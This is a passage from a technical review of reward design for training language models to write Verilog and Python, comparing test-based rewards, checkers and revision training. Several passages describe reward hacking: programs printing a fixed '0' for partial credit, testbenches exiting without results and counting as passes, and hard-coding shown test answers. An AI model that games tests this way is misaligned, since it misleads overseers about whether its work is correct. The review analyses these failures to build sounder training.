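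However, some of DPO's gain may not require test results. The team also built pairs without running tests, by ranking answers on their similarity to the original code. When they measured similarity with BLEU, which scores overlapping sequences of tokens, DPO reached a pass@1 of 52.6% on RTLLM v2, slightly above the 52.4% with testbench pairs. The BLEU version used more than twice as many pairs and did worse on the other measures, with a pass@5 of 62.0% on RTLLM v2 and 61.2% on VerilogEval v2. The evidence for using testbenches therefore comes more from pass@5 and VerilogEval v2 than from pass@1 on RTLLM v2.

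### How the DPO gains vary

DPO raised pass@1 for all six base models on both of these benchmarks, by anything from 0.2 to 2.7 points.

| Base model | RTLLM v2, SFT → DPO | Gain | VerilogEval v2, SFT → DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.5 → 35.2 | 2.7 | 43.3 → 44.4 | 1.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 38.0 → 39.2 | 1.2 | 33.3 → 35.3 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 48.1 → 50.4 | 2.3 | 50.1 → 52.1 | 2.0 |
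| CodeQwen 7B | 46.9 → 47.7 | 0.8 | 45.8 → 46.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 49.8 → 52.4 | 2.6 | 47.9 → 49.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 53.8 → 55.2 | 1.4 | 57.9 → 58.6 | 0.7 |

As with VeriReason, SFT did most of the work. It had already taken the 7B Qwen model from 40.5% to 49.8% on RTLLM v2.

On VerilogEval-Machine, however, the 14B model lost 0.2 points at pass@1 and 0.4 at pass@5, and Mistral lost 0.5 at pass@5. Wang and colleagues also applied DPO to four Verilog models from other teams. They write that it improved all four, but RTLCoder's pass@1 on VerilogEval v2 fell from 39.9% to 39.6%. In their text, they report a 2.4-point gain for RTLCoder at pass@1, but in their table that is the gain at pass@5.

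The pass@k results for the 7B Qwen model are mixed on whether DPO taught it to write anything new. On VerilogEval v2, DPO added 1.5 points at pass@1 but only 0.4 at pass@10, as one would expect if the model mainly became more reliable. On RTLLM v2, the gain at pass@10 was 2.9 points, slightly more than at pass@1.

### Did PPO fail because of reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues think that PPO's result was "likely" due to reward hacking, with the model overfitting to the fraction of tests passed. They do not show a design that games a testbench or report whether the reward rose during training. A rising reward with falling benchmark scores would fit their explanation, while a flat reward would mean that PPO had failed to optimise it. *Agnostics* (2025), a paper on training models in many programming languages, does document hacking of partial credit, including programs that ignored the problem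 and printed a fixed "0".

The team also tried PPO with three rewards for similarity to the original code, based on BLEU, syntax trees and data flow. All four PPO versions scored below the SFT model at pass@1 on both benchmarks, even though three of them didn't use test results as a reward. The model might have over-optimised each of the four rewards, but a problem with the shared set-up is a simpler explanation. It could be a setting such as the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty for drifting from the original model, but the paper doesn't give the PPO settings.

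Wang and colleagues had found with VeriSeek that PPO can work with a syntax-tree reward. VeriSeek updated only a small set of added weights (LoRA) and used designs from OpenCores instead of code from language models. Even so, it got worse after an early peak, so a run that went on too long could look like the one in VeriPrefer.

The drop in scores after PPO was also larger with more attempts. On VerilogEval v2, the model lost 2.4 points at pass@1 and 7.0 at pass@10. This suggests that its answers to a given problem had become more alike, which could happen with or without reward hacking.

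DPO does not always perform better, however. *HLS-Seek* (2026) compares it with GRPO in high-level synthesis, where a tool turns software-like code into a circuit. GRPO raised a score for hardware quality from about 0.2 to 0.5, while DPO left it flat. GRPO had an advantage because it trained directly on that score, but the result is still a reason not to conclude from VeriPrefer's table that one kind of training is generally better than the other.

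### Is the fraction of tests passed a good reward?

A reward can also fail without being hacked, if it ranks wrong answers badly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on software in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models with either the fraction of tests passed (partial credit) or an all-or-nothing reward, keeping everything else the same. For their main model, a 7B reasoning model trained with GRPO, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. Final pass@1 was 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% without, while pass@16 was lower with partial credit, at 55.6% against 57.6%.

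To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every answer in a group had failed at least one test. An all-or-nothing reward gives no signal in such groups. They made one small training update with partial credit and found that it barely raised the probability of a known correct program.

In one example, the task is to compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12345. One program multiplied everything together and then divided, which produced huge integers but passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program had a more useful approach but passed fewer tests because of a logic error. Partial credit reinforces the first program and discourages the second, although the second is closer to a solution.

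Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failed programs into those with fixable errors and those with the wrong approach. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 problems, and in 36.5% of those 318, the best-scoring program had the wrong approach. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, training would have reinforced a program with the wrong approach and discouraged a fixable one.

This could explain why PPO didn't help VeriPrefer, but it's a weaker explanation for why PPO did harm. In Li and colleagues' averages, partial credit never ended more than 2.3 points behind the all-or-nothing reward. Their experiments used GRPO and a similar method, not PPO with a critic. VeriPrefer's DPO pairs also rely on the same test counts, so bad rankings would have affected DPO too.

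Other teams have had more success with partial credit. *T1* (2026) describes rewarding a command-line agent for each check it passed, because complete successes were too rare to learn from. *Beyond Binary* (2026) reports that VeRPO, which also rewards partial success, averaged 55.9% on four software benchmarks, compared with 52.3% for GRPO.

Hardware allows more precise partial credit, because different outputs of a circuit often depend on different parts of the code. If the counter also had an output `carry`, a design could get `q` right and `carry` wrong. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) uses this within DPO. It compares each answer's outputs with those of a reference design under random inputs, and finds an output that is right in one answer and wrong in the other. It then traces the code that output depends on and applies the DPO loss only to those lines.

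The QiMeng-SALV experiments also show that preferring partly correct designs, as VeriPrefer does, can lower accuracy. Pass@1 on RTLLM v2 was 57.1% when the preferred answers were all fully correct designs. Adding partly correct ones lowered it to 55.9%, but restricting the loss to the relevant lines, so that training ignored the faulty parts, raised it to 62.0%.

### Learning a reward instead of counting tests

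Teng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRL*, also started from PyraNet and faced the problem that most early answers received no reward. They trained a separate reward model to score designs. To get its training data, they had a model write ten designs for each problem and ran them against 5 to 10 testbenches written by GPT-4o-mini. If a design passed fewer than 20% of the tests, they gave the model the errors and had it try to repair the design, for up to two rounds. They then replaced the original design's score with the average score of its repairs.

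For example, if a broken counter scores 0.1 and its two repairs score 1.0 and 0.6, the counter's new score is 0.8. This rewards designs for being easy to repair, which comes closer to what Li and colleagues found missing from the raw pass rate. But it also trains the reward model to give high scores to some designs that don't work.

Teng and colleagues also weighted the answers during reinforcement learning. They divided each answer's probability by the average probability and its reward by the average reward. The larger ratio scales the learning signal, and the smaller one scales the penalty for drifting from the old model. If an answer is half as probable as average but earns twice the average reward, the learning signal doubles and the penalty halves. The model can therefore move quickly towards rare good answers.

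In the paper's ablation on VerilogEval, pass@1 was 53.2% with neither change, 65.3% with rescoring, 64.7% with weighting and 69.3% with both. These effects are much larger than any in VeriPrefer, but the paper reports them inconsistently, since another table gives 76.3% for the final model. No run in the ablation uses the raw pass rate as the reward, so it doesn't show whether learning a reward was worthwhile.

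In the same paper, DPO reached 47.6% on the Qwen model and SFT 42.1%, far behind VERIRL's 69.3%. This reverses VeriPrefer's ranking of DPO and reinforcement learning, but the algorithms weren't the only difference. Between two rounds of reinforcement learning, VERIRL had another round of SFT on 39,000 answers, filtered to keep those with pass rates above 80%.

*StepPRM-RTL* (Vijayaraghavan, Nitsure and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual steps as a design is written. It breaks each reference design into steps, each with a short rationale and a code edit. A two-bit counter has five steps: declaring the ports, adding the clocked block, setting the reset behaviour, adding the increment and ending the module. Since a simulator can't test a half-written circuit, a reward model scores each step. It is trained to score reference steps above altered ones and to give higher scores to partial code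 whose structure resembles the finished reference.

A tree search uses these scores to explore alternative steps. The model then learns to imitate the resulting designs, with more weight on those that scored higher, so the final stage is closer to filtered SFT than to PPO.

| Version of StepPRM-RTL | Verilog pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.7 |
| Ordinary sampling instead of tree search | 81.0 |
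| No reward weighting | 79.6 |
| Compilation and test results only, no step scores | 78.1 |

Step scores added 7.6 points, or about 12 of the 156 problems, to what test results alone achieved. They share a weakness with VeriSeek's structural reward. Pass@1 fell when Vijayaraghavan and colleagues gave structural similarity too much weight, and they note that the reward sometimes penalised correct but unconventional steps.

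Some of the advantage of tree search may also come from extra computation. The full method ran 50 simulations for each specification, while the version without the search sampled 20 designs. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a method that scores intermediate steps by generating many continuations from each, and these continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, GRPO with a reward only for the final answer could make 584 updates instead of 50. StepPRM-RTL's reward model avoids most of that computation because it scores a step directly, but the tree search does not.

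## CodeV-R1: comparing designs with a reference under random inputs

VeriPrefer's testbenches came from GPT-4o, which often gets a circuit's expected outputs wrong. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* instead uses a rule-based program, with no language model, to test designs while training CodeV-R1, its 7-billion-parameter Verilog model. The program determines how to drive each circuit, feeds random inputs to the model's design and a golden reference, and compares the outputs.

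### Building the testbench by rule

The program works in four steps:

1. Yosys, an open-source tool that turns Verilog into a circuit, reads the golden reference and lists its inputs and outputs with their widths. The program also finds the clock and any resets. It records which clock edge matters, whether a 1 or a 0 triggers each reset, and whether the reset waits for the clock.
2. For a circuit without a clock, the simulator applies 100 sequences of 1,000 random inputs, or 100,000 in total.
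3. For a circuit with a clock, each of the 100 sequences has 1,000 clock toggles, which make 500 cycles. The simulator resets the circuit properly at the start of each sequence. It then repeats the whole procedure with resets at random moments. If there are several resets, it tries every combination that doesn't conflict.
4. After every input or toggle, the program compares the two designs' outputs. One mismatch is enough to fail the new design.

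Both kinds of run help test the counter that wraps after 9. With a reset only at the start, a counter without the wrap line has plenty of time to reach 10. Random resets expose the counter that ignores `reset` when `q` is 7. If `reset` is 1 in half of the cycles, a reset arrives while `q` is 7 about 100 times in 50,000 cycles.

### A round trip from code to description and back

The golden references came from GitHub, where code rarely has a specification. CodeV-R1 collected about 150,000 pieces of Verilog and had DeepSeek-V3 describe each one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then wrote a new design from each description alone. If the new design matched the original in simulation, the description probably contained what a designer needs.

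If the two designs don't match, CodeV-R1 drops the pair from reinforcement learning. VeriPrefer instead changes the testbench to agree with the original code. In one bad pair, the original was an empty module with some comments, but DeepSeek-V3 had described a complete 32-bit divider. No working divider would match an empty module, so the round trip removes this pair.

The team proves that a perfect round trip implies a correct description and a correct new design, assuming that errors don't cancel. They would cancel if one model called every multiplier an adder and the other built a multiplier whenever it read "adder". A description that omits how the reset works is a more likely problem. If DeepSeek-R1 guesses the reset behavior correctly, the pair stays in the data, and a model that guesses differently in training gets no reward.

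In *VeriThoughts*, Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues (2025) built a dataset with a similar round trip but checked equivalence formally instead of by simulation. A human expert reviewed 100 of the results and found no errors in the 50 pairs that matched. Among the 50 that didn't, the description alone was wrong in 33, the new code alone in 8, and both in 9. In one case, the original register waited for the clock before resetting, but the description called for an immediate reset and DeepSeek-R1 wrote one. These results support selecting data by round trip and suggest that most failures come from the descriptions.

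For SFT, the CodeV-R1 team used about 87,000 of DeepSeek-R1's answers, including ones that had not matched the original. They left out problems that either of two Qwen models could solve in five attempts. For reinforcement learning, they kept only matching pairs and removed those that the SFT model solved in all five attempts, which left about 3,100 problems.

CodeV-R1 also reports a reinforcement learning run without the round trip, using DeepSeek-R1's code as the reference. The reward stayed lower throughout. But the paper doesn't report benchmark scores for that run, and a lower reward on different problems doesn't show that the final model was worse.

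### An all-or-nothing reward

An answer earns 1 if it has the required format and its design never behaves differently from the reference under the random inputs, and 0 otherwise. The only adjustment is a penalty for very long answers. Unlike VeriReason, CodeV-R1 gets no credit for failing code that looks like the reference.

CodeV-R1 trained its model with DAPO, using 16 of the model's answers to each problem. DAPO discards a problem's group of answers if all 16 pass. This happens more often as the model improves, so a batch of fixed size runs short of useful problems. CodeV-R1's version of DAPO estimates how many groups it will discard and generates enough extra ones to fill the batch, which made training 1.25 times faster.

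*iCoder-27B* (2026), a paper on a model for industrial code, also uses an all-or-nothing reward for RTL. It notes that a testbench can exit without reporting a result, which a poorly written script may count as a pass. One testbench tried to open a missing file and stopped before testing the design. The iCoder team therefore gives the reward only for an explicit pass and assigns a separate code to runs that still have no result after a retry.

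### How often the checker is wrong

The CodeV-R1 team compared their testbenches with ones that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for the same GitHub designs.

| | Rule-based testbench | Testbench by DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct designs rejected | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| Planted errors caught, circuits with a clock | 65% | 40% |

The rule-based testbench is better on both counts, but it still passes 35% of the planted errors, and training would reward those designs as fully correct. In a group with four correct designs and three with such errors, about one of the three would pass on average, so about one in five rewarded designs would be wrong.

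The 35% doesn't apply to every wrong answer, because the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for subtle errors, and many of a model's own mistakes are probably cruder and easier to catch. Some of the planted changes may also have left the circuit's behaviour the same, so the testbench would have been right to pass them.

The 0.3% is probably too favourable, because it comes from comparing each reference with itself. A correct design that differs from the reference is more likely to fail. For example, a circuit that displays the digits 0 to 9 has a four-bit input that can also be 10 to 15, and the specification may not define the output for those values. Random inputs will include them, and a correct design will fail if it displays something different from the reference.

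### What 100,000 random inputs miss

Random inputs work well when a bug affects many inputs and badly when it affects very few. An example is a circuit that outputs 1 when two numbers are equal:

```verilog
assign equal = (a == b);
```

Suppose a model writes `assign equal = 0;` instead. The design is useless, but it gives the right answer whenever `a` and `b` differ. If both are 16-bit numbers, a random pair is equal once in 65,536 times. The chance that 100,000 random pairs expose the bug is

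1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^100,000 ≈ 78%

So this design would earn the full reward about one time in five. If `a` and `b` have 32 bits, the chance of exposing the bug is about 1 in 43,000, and it would take roughly 3 billion inputs to have an even chance of exposing it. The same odds apply to any bug that depends on one exact 16-bit or 32-bit value, such as a mistake in handling division by zero.

Each sequence starts with a reset and lasts 500 cycles, so the comparison also misses bugs that take longer than that to appear. For example, if a timer should raise an alarm 1,000 cycles after a reset but never does, every sequence ends before the alarm is due. Running more sequences doesn't help, because each one resets the timer.

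*Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes STG, a tool that chooses inputs according to the type of circuit. It tries every combination of the control inputs, which are usually narrow, and randomises only the data. For a state machine, it works out the possible transitions and looks for inputs that trigger each one, because random inputs rarely reach states that need a long, exact sequence. STG also checks outputs within a clock cycle, since some respond before the next edge. But it would treat two 32-bit numbers as data and randomise them, so it would probably pass the broken comparator too.

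### Using coverage to choose inputs

Coverage can also guide the choice of inputs, as it did in VeriPrefer. *AutoVeriFix* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) does this without a golden design. A language model writes a Python version of the circuit and some test inputs, then adds inputs until at least 85% of the Python lines have run. Another model writes the Verilog and corrects it when its outputs differ from the Python version's. The method relies on language models being better at Python than at Verilog. In the paper's experiments, one model got over 95% of the Python versions right but under 50% of the Verilog.

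AutoVeriFix corrects designs as it writes them and doesn't train a model, though its tests could also supply a reward. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee correct code. Up to 15% of the Python lines may never run, and Python line coverage doesn't show which parts of the Verilog ran. Line coverage also wouldn't help with the comparator, because a single pair of unequal numbers runs the comparator's only line and brings coverage to 100%.

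Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda (2026), in *CovR*, turn coverage into a reward, but for a model that writes test inputs and not designs. The reward is

format × (0.02 + compile × (0.13 + 0.85 × coverage))

where format and compile are each 1 or 0. Coverage is an average of several measures, including toggle coverage, which checks whether each signal has switched between 0 and 1. A testbench that runs and reaches 60% coverage earns 0.66. Toggle coverage would flag the comparator's output, which stays at 0 under most random tests.

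When Abdelatty and colleagues added their model's inputs to two existing verification systems, average coverage rose by 18.95 percentage points. The share of testbenches that caught all ten bugs planted in a design rose by only 1.19 points. Catching all ten is a strict standard, so the testbenches may have improved more than this suggests. But running a faulty line exposes the fault only if the fault changes an output and the testbench compares that output with a correct value.

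The new inputs also lowered the share of testbenches that accepted the correct design by 4.46 percentage points, which Abdelatty and colleagues attribute to hidden mistakes in the model-written references. If such testbenches supplied a reward, better coverage would penalize more correct answers until someone fixed the references.

A model can also be trained directly to catch bugs, but the reported success rates are low. In *GRPO with State Mutations* (2026), a 7B model learned to write test plans, which a larger model turned into testbenches. After training, the correct design passed 33.3% of the tests, and 13.9% detected the planted bug. The weak project testbenches described in *NotSoTiny* had a median coverage of about 67%.

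### Replacing the random inputs with a proof

A formal check would catch the broken comparator at any width. Yubeaton and colleagues use Yosys to connect two designs to the same inputs and add a signal that becomes 1 if their outputs ever differ. A solver then looks for inputs that set this signal to 1. If it finds none, the designs are equivalent within the limits of the search.

Those limits matter for circuits with memory. The published script searches 50 time steps, with all registers starting at 0. Each clock cycle takes two steps, one low and one high, so the search covers about 25 cycles, far fewer than CodeV-R1's 500.

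| Bug | Random inputs, as in CodeV-R1 | Formal check, as in VeriThoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit comparator that always outputs 0 | Caught 78% of the time | Caught |
| 32-bit comparator that always outputs 0 | Caught 0.002% of the time | Caught |
| Timer that fails 200 cycles after a reset | Caught | Missed |
| Timer that fails 1,000 cycles after a reset | Missed | Missed |

VeriThoughts used the result to label data for SFT, not as a reward. To see whether the labels help, Yubeaton and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on different sets of about 10,000 examples with reasoning. These are the pass@1 scores:

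| Training examples | VeriThoughts benchmark | VerilogEval-Human |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check, original code as the answer | 75.5 | 34.6 |
| Failed the check, original code as the answer | 51.0 | 37.2 |
| Failed the check, DeepSeek-R1's code as the answer | 82.8 | 37.3 |

Training on the examples that failed the check produced the best model on both benchmarks. In most of the failures that the expert reviewed, DeepSeek-R1's code fitted a description that didn't fit the original code. The failed examples were also longer, typically around 50 lines compared with 24, so the model may have learned more from them. The result shows that removing every mismatch can throw away useful examples, though it doesn't show that wrong code makes good training data.

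The solver could also supply a reward in reinforcement learning, and its counterexamples would be informative. Zheng and colleagues describe a system, FormalEval, that already provides counterexamples for generated RTL. The main obstacle is probably time. CodeV-R1's training needed at least 614,400 answers (300 steps of 128 problems with 16 answers each). At the reported speed of 15 simulations a second, checking them takes about 11 hours of a 127-hour run. A check ten times slower would take almost as long as the entire run. One compromise would be to simulate every answer and use the solver only on those that pass.

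### Scores before and after reinforcement learning

The table compares the SFT model with the final one. RTLLM v1.1 is an earlier version of the RTLLM design tasks.

| Benchmark | pass@1, SFT → RL | Gain | pass@10, SFT → RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLLM v1.1 | 57.4 → 72.9 | 15.5 | not reported | |
| RTLLM v2 | 57.2 → 68.0 | 10.8 | 77.1 → 81.7 | 4.6 |
| VerilogEval-Machine | 76.2 → 76.5 | 0.3 | 87.0 → 85.7 | −1.3 |
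| VerilogEval-Human | 65.7 → 69.9 | 4.2 | 79.7 → 81.7 | 2.0 |
| VerilogEval v2, from a specification | 65.2 → 68.8 | 3.6 | 77.5 → 81.1 | 3.6 |

The gain of 15.5 points on RTLLM v1.1 is larger than any that VeriReason or VeriPrefer got from test feedback after SFT. It also put CodeV-R1 ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (64.8%), the much larger model that had supplied its SFT data. But CodeV-R1 barely improved on VerilogEval-Machine. The team ran the training once and reported no error bars, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

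The team suggests, plausibly, that the results are uneven because the 3,100 training problems are much closer in text similarity to RTLLM than to VerilogEval. RTLLM has no problems with tables or diagrams, but nearly 30% of VerilogEval v2 problems contain them, and CodeV-R1 solves only 55% of those, compared with 78% for DeepSeek-R1. The model seems to have improved most on designs like those it was trained on. Copied answers are an unlikely explanation because, before training, the team removed SFT examples whose code closely resembled benchmark problems.

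On VerilogEval v2, much of the improvement came from writing valid code. Across two versions of the benchmark, compiler errors fell from 332 to 173, while designs that compiled but failed in simulation fell only from 1,825 to 1,725. Some designs that used to fail at compilation may now fail in simulation, so the second figure could understate progress on logic. Still, a model can make fewer compiler errors without checking what its circuit does.

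The final model also writes longer answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it solved 7.1% of RTLLM v1.1, compared with 72.9% at 16,384. Some of the extra reasoning could be checking, but the team didn't measure how much, or whether the checking corrects errors.

Huang and colleagues are more sceptical, calling the effectiveness of recent complex training and reinforcement learning workflows for RTL "questionable". Their models, trained using only SFT on data filtered with STG, matched or beat recent specialised models. However, they compared different models and datasets, whereas CodeV-R1's table shows one model before and after reinforcement learning.

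### New abilities or more frequent answers?

A pass@k gain that shrinks as k grows suggests that the model gives correct answers more often, and CodeV-R1's results are mixed. On RTLLM v2, the gain shrinks from 10.8 points at pass@1 to 4.6 points at pass@10, or about two of the 50 tasks. On VerilogEval v2, the gain is 3.6 points at both pass@1 and pass@10.

The comparison may not be fair. The paper's main text gives a sampling temperature of 0.6 for the SFT model and 1.0 for the final model, while its appendix gives 1.0 for testing in general. A higher temperature makes answers more varied, which usually helps pass@10 because ten different attempts are more likely to include a good one. If the main text is right, the SFT model might have scored higher on pass@10 at 1.0, and some or all of the apparent gain could disappear. The higher temperature may also have lowered the final model's pass@1,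 so the gains there could be understated.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used many more attempts per problem to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The tests covered mathematics, programming and visual problems, with both models at a temperature of 0.6. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B model scored about 9 points higher at k = 128 without the training. In programming, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

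Training usually makes a model's answers less varied even at the same temperature, which could explain the result. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as random as the original's. This helped a little, but the trained model still did worse than the original at large k. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding answers it could already produce.

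They found that distillation, or SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, does extend what a model can solve. CodeV-R1's results fit this pattern. Its SFT stage, which distilled DeepSeek-R1, raised pass@10 on VerilogEval-Human from 50.2% to 79.7%, and reinforcement learning added 2 points. On RTLLM v2, SFT added 19.5 points and reinforcement learning added 4.6.

Later work disputes the general conclusion. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of program-like puzzles. A 4B model solved none of them in 128 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles. Luck can't explain a change this large, so the result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities, at least on a narrow family of tasks with carefully designed training.

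*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a model may have learned something new even if its score at large k falls. The paper attributes the drop to overtraining, which can hide new solutions in the average score. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. This alone does not prove that the model learned something new, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Stronger evidence is that training only on problems the model had failed eight times out of eight raised pass@256 above the original model's score. Training on easier problems could lower it.

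*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that training strengthens small steps the model can already do, until it can combine them into solutions it could not reach before. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), considers the dispute unresolved. It argues that the training mostly sharpens what a model already does well and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

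CodeV-R1's training set is closer to that edge than most, because the team removed the easiest problems. But DAPO also drops any group in which every attempt fails, so the model learned only from problems it had solved in at least one of its current attempts. Practice on those problems could still help it with harder ones.

Ten attempts at possibly different temperatures can't answer the question for CodeV-R1. A better experiment would take several hundred answers from each model, with equally varied output, and use a stronger checker than random simulation. The stronger checker is needed because if 1% of a model's wrong designs pass, 256 wrong answers to a problem have a 92% chance of including at least one that passes, and the problem is then counted as solved.

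## RLEF and MURPHY: training a model to revise code after seeing test output

CodeV-R1's training signal shows whether a design passed but not which output was wrong, and the model gets no chance to fix the design. RLEF, short for reinforcement learning with execution feedback, is an earlier method for software from Meta (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). It gives the model the results of failed tests as text, lets it try again, and rewards it for the final program. Later methods build on the same idea, including at least two for Verilog.

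### One episode, from first attempt to reward

RLEF trained Llama models on CodeContests, a collection of about 13,000 programming competition problems. Each problem has a few public tests, which contestants can see, and usually a larger number of private ones. An episode goes as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a Python program.
2. A computer runs the program on the public tests.
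3. If any test fails, the model gets the input, the expected output and its own output, or an error message, and a request to try again.
4. This repeats until a program passes the public tests or the model has made three attempts.
5. The last program also runs on the private tests. The reward is 1 if it passes every test, public and private, and −1 if it fails any. Each response without valid code costs a further 0.2.

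One problem is to find, for two given numbers l and r, the largest remainder of a divided by b, where l ≤ b ≤ a ≤ r. For 8 and 26 the answer is 12, the remainder of 26 divided by 14. The 70B model's first program printed 13. After seeing the mismatch, the model wrote a program that tried every possible b, which was far too slow for numbers up to a billion. After feedback that execution took too long, it wrote a third program that calculated the best divisor directly, as `r // 2 + 1`, and passed all the tests.

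### Why the rewarding tests stay hidden

The message after a failed public test contains the right answer. If the same tests decided the reward, a program could earn it by hard-coding each answer with a line such as `if l == 8 and r == 26: print(12)`. Gehring and colleagues prevent this by keeping the private tests out of the conversation. A program that only hard-codes the public answers fails the private tests and receives a reward of −1.

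Private tests penalise a program that is wrong on other inputs, but not a correct general program with a hard-coded exception for one public test.

*MURPHY* (2025), a later method based on GRPO, uses one test suite in training for both the output that the model reads and the reward, so the model could increase its reward by hard-coding the answers it was shown. MURPHY's evaluation uses hidden tests, so hard-coding would not raise its published scores.

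### Controls for whether the model uses the output

RLEF's score is the share of problems solved with one submitted program and a budget of three responses. Training raised the 70B model from 27.5% to 40.1% on the test set, though the paper's text gives the second figure as 38.0%. Most of the controls use the 8B model:

| Training of the 8B model | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 10.5 |
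| SFT on the 70B model's successful episodes | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| Single-turn, plus a separate repair model | 14.8 | 12.6 |
| Three attempts, but no test output | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| RLEF | 17.2 | 16.0 |

The test set is the fairer guide, because the team used the validation set to choose which version of each model to keep.

Single-turn training uses the same problems and rewards as RLEF but allows only one attempt. It barely changed the test score, so practice at writing competition programs can't explain RLEF's gain in that score.

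The separate repair model learned from 1.48 million failed programs, each paired with a randomly chosen correct solution to the same problem. It helped, but less than RLEF. A model may learn repair more easily when it trains on its own mistakes and when the target solution builds on its failed attempt, rather than using a completely different approach as a random correct solution may.

The run without test output bears most directly on whether feedback matters. The model still got three attempts and the same reward, but the message after each attempt said only to try again. It scored about 5 points below RLEF on both sets, or roughly eight of the 165 test problems. However, Gehring and colleagues changed a second thing in this run. Episodes no longer stopped when a program passed the public tests, so the model had to revise even correct programs and could break them. Some of the 5 points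 may come from losing that stopping signal. (The next section covers methods that do without real output, such as *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), in which the model predicts the output itself.)

The team also tested the trained models with unrelated feedback, showing them the output of a wrong solution to a different problem. An episode still ended when the model's own program passed the real public tests. The models repaired far fewer programs, and the loss in pass@1 grew with the number of turns. Since the stopping rule stayed the same, the content of the messages must have mattered. But irrelevant messages could themselves do harm, so the drop may overstate how much real feedback helps.

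When the trained models received unrelated feedback, their pass@10 fell only slightly. They can still reach a correct program by trying different ones, but less reliably. Before training, they often repeated the same program even when the feedback identified the error. RLEF therefore seems to have taught them both to change the program more between attempts and to use the test output to decide what to change.

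### Revising compared with drawing fresh samples

A model limited to three responses can write one program and revise it twice, or write three independent programs and submit one. The table shows how many more points revision scored than independent sampling. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of simpler Python problems with extra tests, and RLEF's training did not include them.

| Model | CodeContests test set | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
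|---|---|---|---|
| 8B before RLEF | −1.3 | −1.4 | +2.2 |
| 8B after RLEF | +6.3 | +2.0 | +6.1 |
| 70B before RLEF | +1.2 | +1.8 | +3.3 |
| 70B after RLEF | +9.8 | +1.8 | +4.6 |

Before training, revising a program on CodeContests worked about as well as starting again, and after training it worked clearly better. The advantage was smaller for the 8B model on the validation set, where it scored 17.2% by revising and 16.2% with independent programs. Most of the improvement there came from writing better programs in the first place.

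The benefit carried over only partly to the other benchmarks. The 70B model's HumanEval+ score rose by 5.4 points, but its gain from revising stayed at 1.8 points, so the improvement came from writing better programs rather than from revising them more effectively. The 8B model did gain more from revising on both benchmarks.

The gain from training shrinks with larger budgets. When the 70B model could generate 100 responses and submit ten programs, RLEF raised its test score from 50.3% to 54.5%, a third of the gain it made with three responses. Gehring and colleagues suggest that training made the answers less varied. For a fixed number of responses, episodes of five turns worked best, and ten turns brought no further benefit.

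These comparisons measure the number of responses rather than the amount of computation. A revision takes more computation than a fresh attempt because the model also has to read its earlier programs and their test results, but an episode that passes the public tests early doesn't use all its allowed responses.

### Credit for an attempt that fails

In the example with remainders, the model wrote two wrong programs before the right one. RLEF assigns each program an advantage, which is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before that attempt. Suppose the final reward is 1 and the critic predicted −0.5 before the first attempt and 0.2 before the third. The first program then gets an advantage of 1.5 and the third gets only 0.8, even though only the third was right. Such errors tend to average out over many episodes, but the signal from each episode is noisy. *LEAP* (2026), a paper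 on code for graphics processors (GPUs), calls this reward dilution.

In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem with a method called μCode. They argue that programming is "one-step recoverable", meaning that a model can write a correct program on its next turn after any series of failures, because correctness depends only on the problem. A wrong attempt therefore sets the model back by at most one turn, and training can treat each turn separately.

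μCode collects every program that the model wrote for a problem, on any turn. A second model, the verifier, scores them, and SFT trains the first model to write the highest-scoring program from every point it had reached:

target for problem x = the program y with the highest verifier score R(x, y)

The argument describes an ideal programmer, who would not need test output at all. Because the target is the same after every failure, the model could also learn to write it without reading the output. The training set had only 374 problems, and the results were mixed. With one program per turn, the 8B model's MBPP score rose from 58.9% to 62.3%, but its score on HumanEval, the 164 Python problems from the Codex paper, fell from 60.4% to 57.9%.

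MURPHY instead gives a failed attempt credit for the revisions that follow it. The model writes eight programs for a problem and then eight revisions of each one that fails, using its test output. Each program's own score is the share of tests it passes. MURPHY then works backwards with one of two rules, shown here for two turns:

- MARS: credit = the larger of the program's own score and the best score among its revisions
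- MERS: credit = (own score + γ × average score of its revisions) ÷ 2, where γ is at most 1

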